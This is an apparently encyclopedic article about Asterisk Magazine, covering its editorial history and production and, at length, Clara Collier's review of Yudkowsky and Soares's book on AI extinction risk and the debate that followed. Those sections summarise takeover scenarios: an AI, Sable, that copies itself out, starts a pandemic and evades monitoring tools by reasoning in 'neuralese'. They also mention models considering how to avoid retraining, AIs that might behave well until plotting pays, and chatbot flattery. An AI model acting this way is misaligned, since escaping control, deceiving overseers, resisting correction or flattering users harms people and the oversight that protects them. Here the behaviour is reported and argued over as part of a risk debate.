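# Asterisk Magazine: its editorial stance and its place between effective altruism and general readers

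## What Asterisk set out to do, and how it describes itself now

Asterisk is a quarterly magazine of long essays on science, technology, policy and culture, available in print and online. Clara Collier founded it in 2022 and still edits it. It grew out of effective altruism and the rationalist community, two overlapping communities with deep roots in the San Francisco Bay Area. Collier wanted it to reach readers outside both.

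Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and acts on them. Its members, who call themselves EAs, put most of their money and effort into a few "cause areas": global health and poverty, the welfare of farmed animals, and catastrophes such as pandemics or uncontrolled AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's central charity, runs conferences and supports hundreds of local groups. In *Managing Editor*, an early job advert for the magazine, the charity described its mission as building a community of people who think carefully about the world's biggest problems and act to solve them. EAs do much of their arguing on the EA Forum, a discussion site.

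The rationalist community grew up around blogs such as LessWrong and is concerned with clear reasoning, probability and the risks of AI. Rationalists like to assign probabilities to their beliefs and revise them using Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far a piece of evidence should shift a probability. Many people are both rationalists and effective altruists. Both groups work out their ideas in very long blog posts, in a vocabulary that newcomers have to learn.

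### The announcement and the first issue

Collier announced Asterisk on the EA Forum in May 2022 as a journal of ideas "from in and around Effective Altruism". She wrote that everything in it should be useful, or at least interesting, to committed EAs. But she aimed it at a "wider penumbra" of people who cared about improving the world and did not routinely read the Forum.

She expected most pieces to deal with the usual cause areas, but she cared more about showing an "EA-ish" way of thinking, by which she meant finding new ideas, taking them seriously and investigating them rigorously while admitting uncertainty. Several of her twelve sample questions were about common EA concerns: how to predict the next pandemic, what AI would do to the economy in five or ten years, and what biosafety specialists could learn from the Soviet and American germ-warfare programmes. Others had little to do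 with the movement. She asked what had happened since the US repealed net neutrality (the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike) in 2018, and why so many people had wrongly been sure that this meant the end of internet freedom. She also asked whether the typical American cow has a life worth living, and why oral rehydration therapy, a cheap drink of sugar, salt and water for people with diarrhoea, took until the 1960s when its mechanism is so simple. The magazine had published an article on that last question by March 2023.

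Collier also ruled out, at least "right now", pure philosophy, "movement evangelism", and what she called meta-EA and other inside baseball. She thought reports on the health of the community could be interesting but lacked broad appeal. Articles would therefore use EA's methods but seldom be about EA itself. Asterisk did later publish some inside baseball. Its California issue, in July 2024, included a conversation between Collier and the writer Jason Crawford about the differences between EA and progress studies (a movement that studies how technology and living standards advance). It also included an essay on "TESCREAL", a critics' label for a group of ideologies that includes EA and rationalism.

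When a forum reader asked about peer review, Collier answered that Asterisk was a popular magazine and that she would choose the pieces herself, asking experts where it made sense. Another reader pointed out that most EA biosecurity researchers would rather not see one of her sample questions, about pandemic pathogens other than those usually considered, discussed widely. Anyone bringing EA's concerns to a larger public faces this difficulty, since the community prefers to keep some of its knowledge quiet. Collier, who had consulted several people in the field, thought writers could discuss which natural pandemics to prepare for without giving bad actors ideas, but agreed it needed caution. She liked the magazine's name because it hinted at risk and stars, and because she enjoyed the pedantry of a symbol that marks footnotes.

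The first issue of Asterisk came out that November with a note from the editors, and the note does not mention effective altruism. It is about COVID-19, AI and the press. During the pandemic, the editors wrote, journalists and health officials had simplified hard questions according to how they wanted the public to act, and these "noble lies" mostly failed. They gave three examples:

- Some officials claimed early on that masks were ineffective, in order to save masks for health workers. Lasting distrust of masks followed.
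- The US Food and Drug Administration, warning people off the drug ivermectin, called it horse paste. It could have told them that the studies in the drug's favour were small, low-quality and sometimes fraudulent.
- For a while data on infections after vaccination went uncollected, because of worries that people would refuse a vaccine they knew to be imperfect.

Only the mask claim is a lie in the plain sense. Vets do give horses ivermectin as a paste, and failing to collect data is an omission. In each case, somebody in authority withheld the evidence or reasoning that would have let people judge for themselves. The editors also asserted the damage more than they showed it. Americans had other reasons to distrust masks, including party politics.

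The editors' remedy was to reason in public. Asterisk's writers would be clear about what they knew, show how they reached their conclusions, make claims specific enough to be wrong, and admit their mistakes. The editors promised that an article "won't tell you what to think". Taken literally, that is an odd promise for a magazine of argumentative essays, and Collier later worded it more carefully.

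### Collier's account in 2025

She did so in October 2025, when Patrick McKenzie, a writer on software and finance, interviewed her on his podcast, *Complex Systems*. She told him that around the time she founded the magazine, much of the long journalism she read on science and policy tried to synthesise an expert consensus without showing the thinking that went into the synthesis. She thought this kind of journalism very valuable when done well. But she found that the bloggers she read were far more open about how they put a story together, and their writing was livelier as a result, though it lacked the rigour of traditional publications. She wanted a magazine that combined the openness and liveliness of the blogs with that rigour.

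This came from a more personal worry about whom to trust. Collier was in the rationalist community in 2022, and she felt that her friends had got some things right about COVID-19 that mainstream sources had not. Other people who did their own research had concluded that vaccines were a plot to kill everyone. She wondered whether it was responsible to trust clever friends over the experts while calling strangers cranks for doing the same. She cited academic papers, but so did Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the vaccine critic who had become US health secretary. She said that nobody can check everything for themselves, and that some institutions had made judgments that discredited them. She had no good answer, and she kept returning to the question of how much an editor should defer to a consensus.

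The 2022 note did not address this problem. It criticized officials for hiding evidence and proposed showing that evidence to readers, which works only if readers can weigh it. Collier still supported this approach. Her "Pollyanna-ish" view was that people should just tell the truth, because even foolish people react quite rationally to being misled. She cited nuclear winter, the theory that a nuclear war would cause extreme climatic effects, as a warning. She thought science communicators had deliberately exaggerated its certainty, which allowed their opponents to accuse them, with some justice, of lying.

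Her rule for the magazine followed from that. She will print things she disagrees with, but nothing dishonest and nothing that pushes readers toward a conclusion its arguments and evidence can't support. Writers may therefore tell readers what to think, as long as they show their reasons. This rule fits what Asterisk publishes much better than the 2022 promise does, and it allows for a piece as opinionated as Collier's own 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

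She also said that writing of this kind reaches a very small audience, one that cares more than most about truth, and that she saw her role as shaping discussion in "a select community". She had no great solution for mass public trust, but she argued that "elite discourse matters" and that nothing guarantees it will be correct. Her remarks lend some support to calling Asterisk an in-group magazine, although these careful readers need not be effective altruists.

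### From a movement to a place

Asterisk's *About* page now calls it "the little magazine of the San Francisco Bay Area". A little magazine is a small, usually non-commercial periodical whose editors hope for more influence than its sales would suggest. The page describes the magazine's territory as the whole world, "a few years in advance", and its aim as putting the Bay's scenes and subcultures in conversation with each other and with everyone else. The editors boast that theirs is the only magazine to have published both Aella, a sex worker and survey researcher well known among rationalists, and Lyman Stone, a conservative demographer. The page doesn't mention EA, even where it names a grant from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of EA causes.

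Asterisk moved away from the EA label more gradually than a direct comparison with the May 2022 post suggests, and the difference partly reflects whom the editors were addressing. In 2022 Collier introduced Asterisk to EAs as an EA journal, but described it differently to everyone else. The first issue never carried the label. Even the job advert for the first managing editor, which Collier linked from her announcement, described a journal for people "who want our species to see the 22nd century" and "a little magazine of big ideas". The advert mentioned EA only in connection with the legal sponsor and at the end of the list of desired skills.

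The editors dropped the EA label even in announcements on the EA Forum, well before the current About page. When they posted the July 2024 issue there, they described Asterisk as a journal of "clear writing and clear thinking about things that matter", a phrase that dates back to the job advert, and left EA out of the description. They used the same line to introduce the eleventh issue of Asterisk in 2025 and the Asterisk science issue in March 2026. The EA Forum's *Asterisk* page, last edited in December 2022, still describes it as a journal of ideas "related to effective altruism".

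The Bay Area identity is newer, but it already appears in Asterisk's *Careers*, an undated job advert from before the present managing editor started. The editors wrote that the world of magazines is based in New York, "but the future is happening ..." They hoped applicants would know the local intellectual scene, "in particular Effective Altruism, rationalism, and/or Abundance". Abundance is a movement to build more housing, energy and infrastructure by removing the rules that slow them down. EA had been the source of the magazine's way of thinking in 2022, but the advert listed it as one of three neighbouring scenes.

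The intended reader has also changed. In 2022 it was someone who cared about improving the world, and the first issue's editors hoped that understanding the world would leave readers better equipped to change it. The About page now describes its readers by temperament, as people who cannot rest until they have tested their assumptions and traced every claim to its source, and it doesn't mention doing good. The magazine also once ruled out inside baseball, but it now promises to put subcultures in conversation with themselves, which is close to the opposite.

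Asterisk's description of its approach has hardly changed. Uncertainty, visible reasoning and checking claims appear in all four statements. Collier mentioned a "healthy dose of pedantry" to Forum readers, and the magazine now calls its team "pedantic, and proud of it". In *Justified True Belief*, her introduction to the 2026 science issue, Collier wrote that trying to understand the world more clearly "always has been" the mission. That describes the method fairly but leaves out effective altruism, the movement whose thinking she first set out to show off.

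The editors do not appear to have explained why they changed the description, and the job advert is the closest thing to an explanation. The advert left EA out of its description of the magazine months before the November 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of EA's largest donors. The collapse badly damaged EA's reputation and is an obvious possible reason for the change, but the timing suggests it was not the only one. A general-interest magazine also has ordinary reasons not to open with the name of a movement most people have never joined.

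### How an article gets into print

Collier is editor in chief, Angela Chen is managing editor, and Nadia Asparouhova is publisher. Sarah Gephart of the studio MGMT handles design, and Daniel G. Siegel handles the website. This line-up is recent. When Collier spoke to McKenzie, she was both editor and publisher, and Jake Eaton was her co-editor. Chen lives in New York, and the editors cite this as proof that they don't publish only about the Bay Area.

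Each issue starts with a theme, and Collier says she likes to choose whatever is preoccupying her. Recent themes have included development, communities, books and science, and the theme for winter 2027 is secrets. Pitches for the print magazine have to fit the theme. In its guide for writers, Asterisk asks for analytical essays of 3,000 to 5,000 words, modelled on blog posts in which the author explains how they answered a very specific question. Collier says the typical piece is about 4,000 words. The editors also take book reviews, interviews and round-table dialogues, but they refuse news articles, trend reports and any pitch containing AI-generated text. For the science issue, Collier tried for six months to commission an article on how far she herself should trust science, but nobody took it on.

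She starts commissioning an issue a couple of weeks before the previous one goes to the printer. Two months from commission to publication is feasible, but she prefers longer because some drafts can go straight to fact-checking while others need up to four rounds of editing. In the early rounds, she tries to point out where an argument loses her or she gets bored, and leaves the author to find a fix, because she thinks problems are easier to diagnose than solutions. She also outlines essays to check whether each step implies the next. She compares editing bloggers who have never had an editor to being a therapist, since she has to guess which changes they will mind. She and Eaton argued about how much of a writer's voice to preserve, but felt "pretty free" to change what sounded bad.

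Fact-checking comes next and takes a lot of time, then copy editing, which takes less. Collier says good people are hard to find for either, because anyone with that much skill and attention to detail can earn more doing something else. Copy editing also involves decisions of substance for a magazine that wants readers to be able to check its claims. In an early article on China's semiconductor industry, one such decision was how to print Chinese names. The author wanted Chinese characters after each romanized name, so that a reader of Mandarin could look the person up on the Chinese internet. It was less clear what to do about Morris Chang, the founder of the chipmaker TSMC, who goes by an English name, or a Chinese Canadian professor who puts his surname last when everyone else in the piece puts it first.

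Everything then has to fit 120 printed pages. The printer has other clients booked and needs to know in advance how Collier will fill them. If one piece runs to twice its planned length, she must cut or drop another, which also affects what goes online. Bloggers have no such limit, and Collier admits that part of her wishes she could run a novella.

The quarterly schedule shapes the choice of subjects as much as the page count does. Because a quarterly can never be fully current, Collier has to ask whether each idea will still be worth reading about months later. She regards this as a blessing and a curse. It keeps the magazine from being "too captured" by the news cycle, which she also guards against by limiting herself to fifteen minutes of Twitter a day. The schedule favours subjects that stay relevant for a long time. Collier, who once meant to become a historian of German academia, wrote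 an essay on one of these, the German origins of the research university. The schedule is awkward for AI, where a detailed claim about what models can do may be out of date before the issue comes out.

Asterisk now also has a blog, Dagger, for shorter, timelier pieces that need not follow an issue's theme. It is named after the mark (†) that printers use for a second footnote, after the asterisk. The print edition goes to subscribers and to the nineteen American shops listed on the magazine's *Stockists* page, nine of which are in California.

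## The 2025 review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

In September 2025 Asterisk published Collier's very hostile review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. She judged the book by her own rule against pushing readers toward conclusions that the arguments can't support. The book came from people very close to the magazine's own community. Yudkowsky and Soares both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name. He also wrote many of the blog posts around which the rationalist community formed, and Collier thinks most people in AI safety probably chose the field because of him, directly or indirectly.

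### The book's thesis

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding. Such an AI would beat every human at almost every mental task. Kraus (2025) sets out their reasoning in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the national security site Lawfare. Engineers "grow" a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than writing it line by line, and nobody can tell from those numbers how it will behave. Training a system to succeed also trains it to want things, in the sense that a chess engine wants to win. But it may not want what the engineers intended, just as evolution favoured humans who survived and reproduced but produced humans who crave ice cream.

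Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with strange goals would have little use for people, and they are confident it would win any conflict with humanity. They illustrate this with a three-chapter story about an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and ends up in control of the planet. They want an international halt to research that could lead to superintelligence. Their proposal would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, when the largest training runs at the time used tens of thousands.

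### Collier's case against the book

In *More Was Possible*, Collier described herself as a rationalist who seriously worries about superintelligent AI. She said the book was aimed at people who hadn't already read millions of words on the subject, so she was the wrong reader for it and couldn't guess whether they would find it convincing. She wanted to know whether its arguments held up, and she thought they had got worse since Yudkowsky first made them.

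Collier's first complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares have not changed their minds. The core MIRI story dates from blog posts of about 2005 to 2008. In it, an AI that is good at AI research improves itself, the improved version is even better at AI research, and the process accelerates until a single system outclasses all of humanity. Rationalists call this an intelligence explosion, or "FOOM". The AI's values end up unrecognizably different from the ones its programmers tried to give it. Yudkowsky then imagined hand-coded AIs and doubted neural networks, the technology behind today's leading systems. He has since admitted that mistake, but Collier objects that his conclusion stayed the same. He and Soares now cite the fact that AIs are grown rather than crafted as a reason to expect alien values, but he already expected them in 2006, when he assumed people would craft AIs. She thinks growing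 AIs from human writing might, if anything, make them less alien. She also points out that chapter five answers five objections, such as that an AI might trade with humans or keep them as pets, and that people were already raising all five in 2008.

Collier mainly objects to the book's certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "humanity only gets one shot at the real test", so nobody will be able to learn from a failed attempt. Collier replies that this assumes today's AIs are too unlike a superintelligence to teach us anything about it. Most people in the field expect enough continuity to do useful work now. Even AI 2027, a fairly extreme scenario that is also the subject of a joint article in Asterisk, describes several competing AIs growing more dangerous over several years, which gives people plenty of chances to catch them. Collier thinks that to get from serious danger to certain death,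 Yudkowsky and Soares need something like a *fast takeoff*, a rapid jump from below human ability to far above it on most intellectual tasks.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* hardly argues for an intelligence explosion. By the reviewer's count, the concept gets two sentences in the introduction. AI progress has been fast, but it has followed fairly predictable scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Yudkowsky once predicted that AIs would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but they have now spent plenty of time there.

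Collier also calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence", arguing that the book uses present-day AI only when it suits the thesis. One of the book's examples is "Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that flew into a jealous rage after failing to break up a journalist's marriage. Collier says that a jealous ex-girlfriend isn't very alien, and that developers have since made such outbursts vanishingly rare. She agrees that their fixes may not work on more capable systems, but thinks the book should have mentioned them.

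Two prominent bloggers, Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, had recommended the book to general readers despite disagreeing with parts of it. Collier would not praise it for raising awareness. She argued that different stories about how AI might take over call for different research and laws, and that the chip limits follow from a very specific set of beliefs. She also admitted that, as a rationalist, she cares more about whether "the arguments are solid". She sent newcomers to Yudkowsky's old blog posts, which she disagrees with but considers coherent. In her only footnote, she defended early modern alchemists, to whom Yudkowsky and Soares compare optimistic AI engineers, by pointing out that Isaac Newton's alchemy reads like lab notes.

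### The reply from MIRI

Max Harms (2025) answered her on LessWrong in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, within about a week of the book's publication. Harms works at MIRI on alignment, the problem of getting AIs to pursue the goals their makers intend. He granted that MIRI had long talked about an intelligence explosion, and he thinks one is at least somewhat likely, but he denied that the book's argument depends on it. Sable can't improve itself much until humanity has already lost, and Harms said Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story that way on purpose. Their claims that AIs have alien minds, that training won't make them nice and that they will seek power don't depend on how fast AI improves. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't insist on a single AI, and write that they could have told the story with thousands. Harms added that continuous progress can lead to an explosion, as it does in AI 2027,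 whose forecasters predicted one by extending existing trends.

He was more puzzled by Collier's claim that gradual progress gives humanity "more than one shot". He compared superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. Existing spacecraft and past missions are relevant to deflecting it, but there is only one chance, because a miss kills everyone. Similarly, work on weaker AIs is good practice on an easier problem, but no amount of it provides a second attempt at the hard one. A weak AI might also behave well only because plotting would gain it nothing, so the first AI able to take over could be the first to plot in earnest.

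Harms also thought Collier had misstated Yudkowsky's view of current safety research. As Harms understands it, Yudkowsky considers that work insufficient rather than irrelevant. Yudkowsky and Soares call researchers who study the inner workings of AI models "heroes".

Some of Harms's smaller objections were less successful. Collier had said that mainstream safety organizations believe chip monitoring would "tank the global economy", and Harms asked how it could. Commenters replied that more than a tenth of the value of the S&P 500 share index depended on AI, so a halt could crash the market. He also read her remark that "present solutions exist" as a claim that developers had solved alignment for current chatbots, and offered to bet against it. A commenter pointed out that she had meant only that techniques worked reasonably well against behaviour like Sydney's. Harms agreed, and regretted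 letting his anger turn into snark.

On another point about current chatbots, though, Collier was too confident. She had written that chatbots flatter users because flattery increases engagement, which makes money, and had called this a "very comprehensible reason". A MIRI employee who had spent months researching flattery replied that nobody really knows why they do it. The leading hypothesis is that models learn to flatter because human raters reward it. If so, training a model harder to please the raters should make it flatter more. On the employee's reading of a 2023 experiment by Sharma and colleagues, one method of such training increased only one of three kinds of flattery, and another increased two. The models were also flattering people substantially before the second method began.

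### What Collier corrected

Collier replied in the comments that she had written drafts distinguishing FOOM, fast takeoff and other kinds of discontinuity, and had then chosen the most extreme wording, which she now agreed was "not accurate". The passages Harms quoted from the first version show how Collier changed the article.

| | First version, as quoted by Harms | Published text |
|---|---|---|
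| What the authors fail to defend | An "intelligence explosion" | "Fast takeoff" |
| What depends on it | It is "load-bearing for everything that follows" | The certainty of doom, and the certain failure of efforts to prevent it |
| Its place in MIRI's thinking | "A key plank of the MIRI story" | A key plank of "previous iterations" of that story |
| Why present work can't help, in the authors' supposed view | Today's AIs are too unlike "the thing on the other side of FOOM" | They are so unlike superintelligence that studying them "can't teach us anything" |

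The second change matters most, because much of the book doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. The last change removes the word FOOM but keeps the claim that Harms objected to. Collier also still calls the explosion "essential" to the next step of MIRI's story.

Collier also added that Yudkowsky had responded to the earlier version by saying his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff, and that she disagreed. Nothing else in the article shows that she changed it, so someone who reads Asterisk but not LessWrong wouldn't learn that its editor considered her original wording inaccurate. The first issue's editors had promised to admit their mistakes, and Collier did so more openly on LessWrong than in the magazine.

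### "Might die" and "will die"

Collier kept her main objection. She wrote that she would agree with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*. But Yudkowsky and Soares had set out to show that no current plan can work, which is much harder. She thought there was a strong case that gradual progress might save us, and that they had failed to answer it. She had never meant to argue that gradual progress definitely would.

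She also accused Harms of hiding an assumption in a definition. He had defined the "It" of the title as a misaligned superintelligence *capable of taking over the world*, but Collier doubted that every misaligned superintelligence would be capable of that. She expects a wide range of ability in which AIs outdo human experts but still can't defeat humanity alone. Sable, for instance, relies heavily on engineered biology, and the biologists she asked were extremely sceptical that anyone could do this without many slow real-world experiments. What happens in that range would depend on how people and other AIs respond.

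The thread then turned to Collier's description of Sable as an AI that wakes up overnight with a new ability and desire to escape. One commenter thought nearly every sentence of her fuller summary might be false. She had written, for example, that Sable develops "neuralese", a way of reasoning in long strings of numbers instead of words, but in the book the engineers build that in. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention models from 2024 that had already thought about how to avoid retraining. Collier conceded that she should have been more specific about neuralese. Another commenter observed that a corrected version would make the same point. Partway through the story, Sable's thoughts shift into something like a new language, which makes it more capable and defeats the tools meant to monitor it, though this jump is less dramatic than the one Collier described.

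Harms accepted much of this. He agreed that the book "fails to provide an argument that it's certain" we'll die, and suggested that Collier was criticizing it for not being a proof, a standard he hadn't applied. Collier thought the difference between certain and possible doom mattered in practice. She argued that if doom is inevitable, the only thing to do is stop anyone from building superintelligence, but if it is merely possible, people have to weigh risks and think about how future AIs might change the situation.

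### How much of each case survives

A commenter quoted a distinction from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, that clears up much of the argument. Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, when an AI could take over if they got it wrong. But he rejects the claim that they can't learn anything useful from experiments before then.

Harms is right about the first claim. Gradual progress would give people more practice, but that doesn't mean they would survive a failure at the critical point. A weaker form of Collier's complaint holds up on the second claim. Yudkowsky and Soares think present research won't be nearly enough. They need a reason to be so sure, and a sudden jump in ability would be one.

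Human incompetence would be another, and Harms relies on it. He imagines Yudkowsky saying that our civilization is too inadequate to solve the problem even if progress is smooth for a decade. In a later post, *Max Harms's Shortform*, Harms named expectations about competence as a big difference between pessimists like him and more hopeful people. The argument from incompetence doesn't require a discontinuity, but companies and governments can change how they behave, so it supports "probably" much better than "certainly".

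In that later post Harms softened toward Collier and other believers in gradual progress. He wrote that they might expect early AIs to be nearly *corrigible*, meaning willing to let people correct them, so that careful iteration could fix the remaining problems. If so, he owed them an "oops/sorry/thanks". He still doubted that the AI companies would be careful enough. He also recalled a good reply from the book, that a clever scheme for getting several tries must itself work on the first try.

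Other critics found the same gap as Collier. Kraus, who doesn't mention her review, wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect such a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones beyond control. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) compared future AIs to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world. They argued that AIs will pass through a similar middle stage, during which people can fix problems. The three founded an AI company, Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an obvious interest in the answer. The blogger at Bayesian Investor thought Yudkowsky and Soares had tried to move beyond the idea of a sudden FOOM but still sounded as if they were assuming one. That may be why careful readers couldn't agree on whether the book depends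 on a sudden FOOM.

Some of Collier's evidence about AI is out of date. In September 2025 she wrote that current systems struggle to form goals and carry out long-term plans, and that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. By late 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in all.

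### Scrutiny or solidarity

Harms had read Asterisk since it began and had hoped its review would "get the details right and help our cause". He wanted criticism from friends and fellow rationalists, but he thought they could dispute Yudkowsky's confidence and still use the occasion to tell the world that the risks were unacceptably high.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* collected similar complaints. Aella, whom Asterisk's editors boast of having published, imagined a man warning the public about an approaching asteroid while his fellow scientists complain that it is 20% slower than he says. Mowshowitz called the review the most disappointing one, given the standards he expected of Asterisk, and said that reading it felt like "arguing with a phantom". Rob Bensinger of MIRI ranked it among the worst. Jeffrey Ladish didn't think Collier could state the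 authors' view in terms they would accept, though he agreed that Yudkowsky had been wrong about the gap between the village idiot and Einstein. The philosopher Will MacAskill, a leading effective altruist, agreed with Collier that the book relied on a sudden jump in ability, and the economist Tyler Cowen linked to both of their criticisms.

Collier and Harms were closer on the danger itself than their exchange suggests, because Collier also thought the chance of everyone dying was unacceptably high. She said so in a LessWrong comment, but in the review she mentioned only in a parenthesis that she worries about superintelligence, without saying how much. She later called it "probably a rhetorical mistake" to have said so little about her own beliefs. Including her view of the risk would have made the review more informative for outsiders without making it less critical.

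Other reviewers managed to combine the two. Transformer's *Book Review* says in its headline that the book "should be an AI wakeup call" and is also "a chore to read". Kelsey Piper's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, in The Argument, opens by saying that the only question that matters is whether the authors are right. Collier asked nearly the same question, but she judged the book largely as a contribution to a debate that its intended readers had never followed. Her advice that they read blog posts almost twenty years old is more useful to an aspiring rationalist than to someone deciding what to think about AI.

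The review could also do MIRI practical harm. In December 2025, *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* asked EA Forum readers for donations, with a target of $6 million. Yarrow, a forum member, quoted Collier's "incisive" review at length and argued that MIRI had never explained why its case survived the arrival of modern neural networks. Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, answered that the choice of technology had never been crucial to the case. He added that Collier had got basic facts about the book so wrong that he wasn't convinced she had read it.

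## Articles that question effective altruists, rationalists and AI forecasters

Asterisk has published articles like Collier's review of the MIRI book since its first issue, in which one well-known effective altruist criticized another's bestseller in detail. Later pieces include an essay on how tedious rationalist blogs have become, an investigation of rationalist groups that turned abusive or violent, and a joint statement by AI forecasters who disagree strongly about the long run.

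### Piper on longtermism

Piper (2022), in *What We Owe The Future*, reviewed William MacAskill's book of the same name, an introduction to longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future is one of the main moral priorities of our time. Piper, a longtermist journalist who had founded Stanford's EA student group, wrote that she agreed with 99% of the worldview but felt "profoundly mixed" about the book.

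Piper writes that EAs hardly disagree about whether future people matter. Those who work on clean water or cash transfers instead usually doubt that anyone can predictably improve the lives of people in the far future. MacAskill therefore had to show that people can do this on purpose, and Piper thinks he showed only that it sometimes happens, as when abolitionists changed the next century or more and Confucianism outlasted its rivals. She wants to know how many people tried something similar and failed, and how many founded institutions that survived but came to stand for something else. She thinks EAs should know to ask for these odds. GiveWell, a charity evaluator in the movement, has spent more than a decade trying to work out how cost-effective deworming drugs for children are, and its error bars have narrowed only a little.

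Piper also thinks MacAskill's examples cover too little time. He argues that speeding up economic growth might not matter much, because growth will eventually hit hard technological limits anyway. She applies the same standard to abolition. Without the British campaign, slavery might have lasted decades or even centuries longer. Ending it was a humanitarian triumph, but mostly for people alive at the time and their children and grandchildren. If a thousand-year delay hardly counts, abolition is a poor example of shaping the distant future.

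One argument that would close the gap is that if people build superintelligent machines that keep steering civilization by today's values, changing values now could matter for as long as civilization lasts. MacAskill calls this "value lock-in". Piper says the book only alludes to the connection, and that readers without much background in longtermism would find it nearly impossible to follow.

Piper also disagrees with MacAskill about AI. In a footnote he puts the chance of humanity losing control to AI this century at around 3%. He thinks it more likely that people will know how to give AIs goals and will choose parochial ones. Piper, like most longtermists in AI safety, thinks people are more likely to fail at giving AIs the goals they want. In that case better human values won't help, and the priority is to make sure humanity has a future at all. She suspects this disagreement is why his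 practical advice, such as voting and being a "moral weirdo", feels so thin.

Her demand for odds is a good one and easy for a newcomer to follow, but she doesn't meet it herself. She credits longtermists with "some genuine accomplishments" in reducing the risk of extinction but names none. She also thinks humanity is "likely" to make a mistake that kills everyone, but gives no probability. When she posted the review on the EA Forum, William Kiely asked whether "likely" meant more than 50%.

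Forum readers still liked the review. Commenting on the forum post, which was also titled *What We Owe The Future*, Corentin Biteau welcomed some humility so soon after FTX had collapsed. In Astral Codex Ten's *"Is Wine Fake?" In Asterisk Magazine*, Scott Alexander recommended the review for its insight into "the battle over the word 'long-termism'", which is an insider's reason to read it. Piper noticed that the public had received the book more warmly than EAs had, though she quoted a Washington Post columnist, Christine Emba, who had also complained of "selective rigor".

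Two weeks later, an outside critic challenged the premises of lock-in itself, whereas Piper had concentrated on which way AI was likely to go wrong. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) disputes MacAskill's claims that society is still malleable, that people can shape its future values, and that it will later set like cooling glass.

### Han on rationalist blogs

In *Rat Traps*, which Asterisk published in November 2024, Sheon Han treated rationalist blogs as a literary genre that had gone stale. Han, a writer and programmer in Palo Alto, discovered the blogs in 2015 and enjoyed them for years, but he never felt drawn to a meetup and was never part of LessWrong.

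He thought too many people had parroted terms like "updating", "inferential distance" and "legibility", though he didn't object to the terms themselves. He was also tired of articles explaining Bayes' theorem, and wanted rationalists to work on neglected subjects such as container logistics.

Han wrote that the rationalists' reading had narrowed too, to what he called Silicon Valley's "shadow canon". It includes *Seeing Like a State*, by James C. Scott, from which rationalists took the term "legibility", and *Impro*, a book on improvised theatre, but no fiction other than science fiction. Beyond the canon, he wrote, they mostly cite each other's blogs. Han thought the rationalists, whom critics often call a cult, were turning into a fandom, with Scott Alexander as the father figure whose approval everyone craves.

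Han expected readers to call this quibbling about style. He argued that people stop noticing a truth they have heard many times in the same words, so new wording can sometimes shift a belief when more evidence can't. He added that outsiders are hard to persuade in a dialect they don't speak. This is a fair argument for giving bloggers an editor, and Han called Asterisk "a welcome antidote". He disclosed in a footnote that the magazine had paid him, though not for this praise.

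Han has much weaker evidence that the genre has declined. He went back to LessWrong for the first time in many years and read Yudkowsky's two latest posts. In one, about universal basic income, Yudkowsky's friends ask the questions he needs them to ask. The other is about 7,700 words long, and the top comment pointed to a paragraph that summarized most of it. These criticisms are fair, but both examples come from one writer whose style, as Han himself says, has hardly changed in nearly two decades.

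Asterisk announced the piece on the EA Forum as "the rationalist essay review you've all been waiting for". LessWrong readers were less enthusiastic. In a thread there titled *Linkpost*, one commenter found the essay well written and funny but thought "a lot of it is wrong". They had looked through the first 30 or 40 posts on LessWrong and found only one that came close to being about Bayes. That is a small sample, and Han was also writing about other blogs, but he hadn't done a count himself. The commenter also rejected Han's claim that rationalists have got weirder over time, and asked whether a larger share of them had signed up for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) in 2009 or in 2024. Another commenter liked the warning about fandom best, and a third couldn't tell what Han wanted rationalists to change.

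Han explains where LessWrong came from, but a newcomer would still struggle to follow him. His jokes assume that you know the blog Ribbonfarm and the TV series *Girls*, and he doesn't explain two fringe movements he mentions, NRx and e/acc, saying only that he is sorry for anyone who understands the names. He criticizes rationalists for writing in a register that has "already internalized its audience", but he does the same for an audience that also reads literary magazines.

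### Brennan on rationalist cults

In August 2025 Asterisk published *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* by Ozy Brennan, a rationalist, blogger and animal welfare researcher. Brennan tried to explain how a community devoted to clear thinking had come to host perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. Brennan interviewed ten people associated with such groups, and others who knew the community's early history. The interviewees included exes, former clients and the father of Brennan's child's best friend.

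Most of the article concerns three groups:

- The Zizians are a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists, named after the blogger Ziz, with links to six violent deaths.
- Leverage Research was an independent research organization that tried to build a complete theory of the mind. Some of its researchers came to believe in demons, and its factions fought each other with occult rituals.
- Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival with a metaphysical system based on a role-playing game. Brennan describes its leader, Brent Dill, as an alleged rapist.

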